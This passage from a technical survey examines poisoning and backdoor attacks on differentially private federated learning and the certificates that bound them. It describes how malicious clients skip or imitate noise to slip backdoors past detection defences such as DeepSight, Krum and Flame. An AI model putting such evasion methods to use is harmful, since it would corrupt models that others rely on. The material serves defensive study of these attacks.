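The coin-flipping survey from the introduction is a local protocol, and it shows how much a dishonest report can count. The researchers estimate the share of people who have broken the law as twice the share of "yes" answers, minus 1/2, so each "yes" counts as 1.5 people and each "no" as −0.5. On average, an honest respondent counts as 1 if they have broken the law and 0 if they have not. Someone who ignores the coin and always answers "yes" counts as 1.5.

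This effect grows with stronger privacy. In the general version of the survey, a "yes" counts as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) people, which is 10.5 at ε = 0.1. If nobody has broken the law but 1% of respondents always answer "yes", the researchers will estimate that about 10.5% have broken it. If the same 1% had lied about their past but flipped the coins honestly, the estimate would be 1%. The researchers can't identify the dishonest answers, because 47.5% of the law-abiding respondents also say "yes".

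Cheu, Smith and Ullman studied such manipulation attacks in 2021 and, according to Naseri and colleagues, derived lower bounds on how much manipulation local protocols allow in various tasks. A defender using these protocols can't rule out distortion up to those bounds.

Model updates have the same weakness on a larger scale. If a user clips an update to length S and adds noise with standard deviation S to each of 100,000 parameters, the noisy update has a length of about 316S. A server that rejects unusually long updates must accept this length to avoid rejecting honest users. A malicious update of the same length without noise could therefore contain more than 300 times as much signal as any honest one.

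When the server adds the noise, this doesn't happen, because it clips each update to S first.

### Malicious users who leave out the noise

Naseri and colleagues measured this effect in training on handwritten digits with 100 users, 30 of them malicious. All 100 took part in every round. When everyone added noise, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 35%, and ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. When only the honest users added noise, ordinary accuracy still fell to about 76%, and the backdoor worked better than it had with no defence.

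Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied attackers who want to ruin the model altogether. They tested three protocols with 20 clients, two of them malicious. In LDPSGD, which Naseri and colleagues used, clients add noise to their gradients during training. PrivateFL does this too, and also gives each client a private layer that adapts its inputs to the shared model. In LDP-FL, clients train normally and then replace each model parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen at random with probabilities that make the average equal the original value.

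The table shows some of the resulting error rates. All the tasks have ten classes, so an error rate of 90% is no better than random guessing.

| Protocol and data | No attack | Malicious clients add noise | Malicious clients skip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, handwritten digits | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| LDPSGD, CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% |
| PrivateFL, clothing images | 22.2% | 48.9% | 60.0% |
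| LDP-FL, handwritten digits | 11.3% | 64.1% | 88.3% |
| LDP-FL, clothing images | 18.9% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.7% | 53.5% | 51.9% |

Leaving out the noise usually made the attack stronger, but two malicious clients could do great damage even when they added it. In LDPSGD and PrivateFL, clients clip the gradients of individual records, but nobody limits the norm of the finished update. A malicious client can therefore enlarge its update by training for longer. Even random updates raised LDPSGD's error rate on the digits to 30.9%.

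LDP-FL fits the survey calculation more closely, because a malicious client has to send one of two permitted values for each parameter. The randomness requires these values to be far apart. At ε = 0.75, the setting for the digits, they are 2.8 times as far from the centre as an honest client's parameter can be before randomisation. An honest client's random choices between them partly cancel out, but a malicious client can choose the more harmful value every time.

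These attacks break the assumption that every client runs the private training code, but the systems they targeted had no robustness certificate anyway. The ε per record in LDPSGD and PrivateFL was 13 for the digits and clothing images and 85 for the photographs. At ε = 13, certifying a prediction against one changed record would require F_A to be about 200 billion times F_B, even with δ = 0. The ε of LDP-FL is much smaller, but it applies to each parameter separately, and a network has many thousands of parameters.

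### Noise as a disguise

A malicious user who leaves out the noise gains influence but is easier to detect, since everyone else's update is noisy. Li and colleagues asked whether an attacker could gain that influence and still avoid detection.

The experiments used 120 clients, each running private training with record-level noise. Thirty clients took part in each round, and 20% of the clients were malicious. Half of each malicious client's data contained the backdoor. The privacy parameter ε was 5 for handwritten digits and tweets and 20 for two sets of photographs, with δ = 0.00001. The server also ran one of six defences that look for suspicious updates.

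In this attack, the malicious clients coordinate. Each one sends an update that resembles an honest noisy update, but the disguise hardly weakens the backdoor once the server has combined the updates. Across all datasets and defences, the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average. The success rate was 57.5% when malicious clients added ordinary noise and 51.9% when they added none.

The success rates on handwritten digits at ε = 5 show where the gain came from.

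| Defence | Ordinary noise | No noise | Coordinated disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 77.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Flame | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

DeepSight kept only 4% of the malicious updates without noise, but it kept all of those with ordinary noise. Li and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions of the updates. In training without privacy, malicious updates point in similar directions, which makes them detectable. Random noise in many dimensions makes almost any two updates nearly perpendicular, so this similarity disappears. Krum and FreqFed did even worse against the updates without noise, keeping about 98% of the malicious ones and only 42% of the honest ones.

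Stronger privacy helped this attacker because the added noise hid the malicious updates. At ε = 1, the attack's success rate was at least 98.9% against every defence. At ε = 10, the noise hid the updates less well, and Krum, Flame and FreqFed cut the rate to between 11% and 14%. This is the opposite of the pattern in the certificates, where a smaller ε means a tighter limit on the attacker.

The average of 90.3% includes some poor models. Ordinary accuracy was about 90% on the digits, around 60% on tweets with two possible labels, and 27% on the ten-class photographs in one set of tests. Backdooring a model that hardly works is weaker evidence, so the results on digits are the most convincing.

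The attack also needs several malicious clients in the same round. In a test with random selection and ε = 1, it worked more than 97% of the time on the digits when 20% of clients were malicious. When only 5% were malicious, it worked 37.5% of the time without an additional defence.

The findings of Li and colleagues undermine local noise as a practical defence, especially when it is combined with rules that filter updates, but they don't contradict the certificates of Xie and colleagues. Li and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the idea that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust, and they cite the certificates as part of that idea.

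The instance-level certificates assume that every client runs the private code honestly, and some of these attackers did not. They also poisoned too many records. With 60,000 training images spread over 120 clients, 24 malicious clients poison about 6,000 images. At ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the basic formula can certify a prediction against at most one poisoned record, even if the prediction is perfectly confident. The malicious clients who added ordinary noise did follow the privacy protocol, so their attack fell outside the guarantee only because it poisoned too many records.

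The user-level certificates concern a different system, in which the server adds the noise. Honest updates arrive without noise, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would then have none to imitate.

Adding noise on the server as a countermeasure reduced the attack's success rate on the digits from 99.9% to 42.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, roughly the level of guessing. The clients were still adding their own noise in this test, so the honest updates carried both kinds. This makes the result weak evidence about systems in which only the server adds noise.

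### Adaptive and coordinated attackers

Real attackers can watch the global model change, share information and work around a defence they know about. Defences without a proof can do much worse against such attackers. Wang and colleagues combined LDPSGD with Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the others. With three malicious clients out of 20, ordinary attacks raised the error rate on clothing images from 22.4% to at most 30.6%. An adaptive attack, in which the same share of malicious clients intercepted the honest updates and shaped their own to pass the filter, pushed error rates above 60%.

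The user-level certificates cover attackers who adapt. Xie and colleagues state that their analysis applies to any attack strategy with a bounded number of malicious users, but their definition of privacy compares two fixed datasets. An attacker who chooses each update after seeing the latest model has no fixed dataset, so their claim needs a further step in the argument to cover this case.

Let the unit that changes be the malicious user's strategy, meaning any rule for choosing the next update from everything seen so far. Suppose that a run with this user and a run without them have produced the same models up to some round. The honest users then behave the same way in both runs, because their updates depend only on the current model and their own data. The sums can differ only by the malicious user's update, which the server has clipped to length S, the same limit that the accountant uses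 for an ordinary user. The accountant also allows each round to depend on the results of earlier ones, because honest training does too, so the total ε doesn't change.

Malicious users can't raise the limit S on each of them by coordinating or by intercepting the honest updates. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the attackers coordinated to avoid detection. Avoiding detection doesn't help against UserDP-FedAvg because it doesn't try to detect malicious users.

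Under instance-level privacy, the same reasoning covers poisoned records that change between rounds. A record that changes still counts as one poisoned record, as long as the user's code clips its gradient at every step and picks batches at random.

The limit on malicious users applies to the whole training run. An attacker who controls one phone at a time and switches to a new one every round has used 300 malicious users after 300 rounds. A certificate against three malicious users covers an attacker who keeps the same three phones throughout, but not the attacker who switches. An attacker who can also take over phones just after the server selects them defeats the random selection as well.

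## Certificates that do not rest on differential privacy

In the experiments described so far, differentially private training certified predictions against only a few malicious users. Other methods limit an attacker's influence without protecting anyone's data. Some of them certify predictions against many more malicious users, and others require training only one model.

### Votes among groups of users

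In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many global models, each with a small random group of users, and let the models vote on every input. A malicious user can completely corrupt the models it helps to train but cannot affect the others.

Suppose that m of n users are malicious and each group has k members. A random group contains no malicious user with probability

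r = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

In the worst case, every model trained with a malicious user switches its vote from the top class to the runner-up. If these classes have shares p_A and p_B of the votes, the top class still wins when

p_A − p_B > 2 · (1 − r)

Cao and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the training algorithm.

Their main experiment divided the MNIST digits among 1,000 users and used groups of ten. With 20 malicious users, r is about 0.82, so the top class needs just over 68% of the votes. Training a model for every possible group is infeasible, so they trained 500 models and allowed for sampling error. With all ten digits as classes, certified accuracy against 20 malicious users was 88%.

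Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious users. Even if all 500 models agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.968 after allowing for sampling error, which is enough to certify a prediction against at most 60 malicious users. Training every possible model would raise that limit only to 66. Training each model on a smaller group of users would raise it further but make each model less accurate.

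They also used smartphone sensor data from 30 people. With groups of two, there are only 435 possible models, so they trained all of them and had no sampling error. That ensemble can certify predictions against at most eight malicious users.

These counts do not need to be halved, because they already refer to malicious users who replace honest ones. By the same measure, the private digit models of Xie, Long and colleagues, which distinguish only two classes, are certified against one malicious user out of 200.

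The voting method can also be described in terms of differential privacy. If one user turns malicious, the distribution of a randomly trained model changes only through the groups that include this user, which make up k/n of all groups. Training one such model is therefore differentially private under replacement, with ε = 0 and δ = k/n. At ε = 0, the condition for certified prediction becomes F_A > F_B + 2δ, and substituting the exact δ for m users, 1 − r, gives the inequality above. The guarantee is worthless for privacy, because even with δ = 0.01, as in the digit experiment, a model could reveal all the data of the ten users who trained it.

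The extra work for users is moderate. With 500 groups of ten, each of the 1,000 users helps train five models on average. But each model took 3,000 rounds, and the operator has to keep all 500 to make predictions.

*FLCert* (2022) extends the method to disjoint groups. Each user trains only one model, so m malicious users can change at most m votes. If 1,000 users form 100 groups and the models vote 90 to 10, the prediction is guaranteed against 39 malicious users, and the guarantee has no sampling error. Random groups of ten with the same vote shares would protect against 49, but only if the operator knew the shares exactly.

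Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, does the same for data held in one place by splitting the training records into disjoint parts and training a model on each. It doesn't protect against malicious users whose records are spread over many parts, because one user can poison all of its records. Cao and colleagues make this objection to record-based ensembles in general. Keeping each user's records in the same part solves the problem and produces disjoint groups of users, as in *FLCert*.

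### Noise on the global model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies predictions after a single training run. In each round, the server averages the users' updates, shrinks the global model's parameter vector to length ρ if it is longer, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions.

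The certificate limits the size of a backdoor's changes to the training examples. It assumes that R attackers poison the model together in a single round and train honestly otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance, between the poisoned and clean models is then at most

(2R/σ²) · Σ (p·γ·τ·η·q·L·‖d‖)² · Π (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)

The sum runs over the attackers and the product over the rounds after the attack. For each attacker, p is its weight in the average, γ the factor by which it scales its update, τ the number of local steps, η the learning rate, q the poisoned share of each batch, and ‖d‖ the size of the change to each poisoned example. L limits how fast the gradient changes with the data. The prediction is certified if this bound is at most −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

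For vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, that threshold is 0.316. In a hypothetical example with σ = 0.01, ρ = 10, ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 5% poisoned examples, one attacker who scales its update enough to cancel the averaging (pγ = 1) may change each example by at most 0.07. If the attacker has a weight of 1/20 and doesn't scale its update, the limit rises to 1.4. The operator therefore has to assume a value for the scaling factor, whereas UserDP-FedAvg clips each update, which makes scaling pointless.

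The product describes how honest training after the attack reduces the damage. At ρ/σ = 3, each later round multiplies the bound by 0.997, so 100 rounds reduce it by about a quarter. At ρ/σ = 5, 100 rounds reduce it by less than 0.01%.

That reduction may not even apply to the votes as CRFL computes them, because the product concerns the distribution of models over all the training noise, while the votes come from noisy copies of one trained model. A safer argument compares two runs with identical training noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, honest training never moves the two models further apart, so a certificate still holds without the product if it uses the noise level of the final copies instead of σ.

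The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested logistic regression on loan records, handwritten digits and handwritten letters. Their formula for L also assumes that the original and altered examples have the same label, so the radii in the experiments bound the size of the trigger pattern but do not account for the label change that usually comes with it.

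CRFL gives no useful privacy. The server clips the global model rather than individual users' updates, so one user can move the clipped model by up to 2ρ, which is 2,000 standard deviations of the noise in the hypothetical example.

### Every model an attacker could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also trains a single model, but for each parameter it keeps an interval that contains every value a small change to the data could have produced. It fixes the initial parameters, the order of the records and settings such as the learning rate, so the same data always gives the same model.

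At each training step, the method carries these intervals through the network to find an interval for the gradient of each record. Suppose the attacker can replace up to n of the b records in a batch. Training then has to clip each coordinate of every gradient to between −κ and κ, since a new record could otherwise have any effect at all. The lowest possible average gradient in a coordinate is

(sum of the b − n smallest lower bounds − nκ) / b

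and the highest uses the b − n largest upper bounds plus nκ. The update widens the parameter intervals, which widen the gradient intervals in the next step.

After training, the operator runs a test input through the network with the final intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change to the data can alter the prediction. This certificate applies to one deployable model and has no sampling error. Because the certificate concerns only datasets close to the actual one, it can cover deterministic training, which differential privacy can't.

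The intervals are often much too wide, because the calculation lets the attacker choose different records for each parameter. In a test with 128 data points, ten parameters and one flipped label, the intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. An exact optimisation reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. With the faster method, Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes over the data to get a meaningful guarantee.

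In their comparison on MNIST, they allowed the attacker to flip labels and reduced each image to 32 features, because the intervals are especially loose with many classes. Computing the interval certificates took a few seconds. Deep partition aggregation needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, but it certified more predictions at every number of flipped labels.

The method did better when used to fine-tune only the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans came from a new disease class whose labels might be wrong. Certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning until 600 labels per batch were wrong. The guarantee against triggers was weak. Even without poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% when each input value of the test image could change by 0.009.

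The same calculation covers machine unlearning, in which people ask an operator to remove their data from a model. If a prediction is certified against the removal of n records, retraining without them would not change it. An operator could keep the model online until n people had asked for removal, if it returned only certified predictions.

Certificates of this kind can also provide privacy, the reverse of deriving robustness from privacy. Private prediction adds noise to each answer instead of to the training. Changing one record can switch a two-class model's answer from 0 to 1, and standard Laplace noise at ε = 2 then gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. If a certificate shows that replacing any 15 training records cannot change a particular answer, the noise needs to cover only a "smooth sensitivity" of e^(−15ε/6), or 0.0067. Cauchy noise of the required size gives the wrong answer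 about 1.3% of the time. Each answer still uses up some of the privacy budget.

### Comparing the certified numbers

| Method | What the certificate limits | Models trained | Privacy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private federated training | Number of users or records | 1,000 | Yes, for one released model | One replaced user of 200, two digits |
| Votes among user groups | Number of users | 500 | No | 88% certified against 20 users of 1,000, ten digits |
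| Deep partition aggregation | Number of records | 3,000 | No | More flipped labels than Abstract Gradient Training |
| CRFL | Size of the change, for an assumed attack | 1 | No | Logistic regression only |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Number of records, and optionally the size of the change | 1 | Only with noise on each answer | 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |

All five methods were tested on MNIST, but the results can't be used to rank them. The experiments differ in the number of users, the number of classes and the model, and a flipped label is a much weaker attack than an arbitrary update. CRFL's limit on the size of a change also can't be converted into a number of users.

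The closest comparison is between private training and voting, and it favours voting by a wide margin. Some of that margin comes from longer training and larger networks of users, and better privacy accounting would narrow it. But an operator who wants only robustness and can store hundreds of models has little reason to start with private training.

### Filtering updates before or after the noise

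An operator who also wants privacy could combine private training with a robust aggregation rule. The certificates of Xie, Long and colleagues still hold if the rule counts as post-processing, which depends on where the noise is added.

In InsDP-FedAvg, each user's update is already private when it leaves the device, so the server can take a median or discard suspicious updates without changing the guarantee. InsDP-FedSGD also adds noise on the device, but its privacy accounting relies on the combined noise of all m users. Each update carries only one user's noise, so if the server uses a rule that examines updates individually, the effective noise level falls from σ√m to σ.

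In UserDP-FedAvg, the server adds noise after combining the updates. An aggregation rule such as the median or Krum would therefore run before the noise, so its privacy wouldn't follow from post-processing. Suppose 21 users send clipped updates along one line, 11 of them at +S and ten at −S. The median is +S. If one user moves from +S to −S, the median becomes −S, a shift of 2S, while the average moves by only 2S/21. Noise calibrated for the average would be 21 times too small for the median. Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours, can jump between the two groups in the same way.

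The trimmed mean works better. In each coordinate, it discards the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. If one user's value changes and the number of updates stays the same, the sum of the remaining values changes by no more than that user's value did, so the noise that protects the plain sum also protects the trimmed sum. But the server divides by m − 2b instead of m, so with 20 users and b = 4 the new model contains 67% more noise. Since ε stays the same and the models become less confident, trimming would probably reduce certified accuracy, even if it helped against real attacks.

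When clients add the noise, filtering doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but the filter may stop working. In *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Qi, Wang and Huang trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 15% of them malicious. Local noise cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor on MNIST from 99.8% to 14.5%. When the attackers left out the noise and scaled their updates up about a hundredfold, to the length of the honest noisy ones, the success rate returned to 99.8%.

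Standard aggregation rules did badly against this attack, because the honest updates were now the outliers. These are the results on MNIST:

| Aggregation | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| Median | 79.5% | 18.4% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.8% | 100.0% |
| Clipping on the server | 86.1% | 67.0% |
| Robust-DPFL | 97.4% | 0.4% |
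| Perfect filter | 98.4% | 0.2% |

Qi and colleagues propose a rule called Robust-DPFL. It averages all the coordinates of each update, which nearly cancels independent noise but not a scaled-up malicious update. The server then sorts the updates into two clusters by the size of this average and discards the cluster with the larger averages.

The rule has no certificate. An attacker who knows the rule can easily bring the score to zero by subtracting the average from every coordinate, which usually changes a long update very little.

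Noise also lowered accuracy when the filter worked. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training under a backdoor attack reached 68.4% accuracy on clean images, while training with noise and a filter that removed every malicious update reached only 36.5%. When Qi and colleagues strengthened privacy further, Robust-DPFL lost accuracy and became slightly less effective against the backdoor. They suggest that the extra noise makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart.
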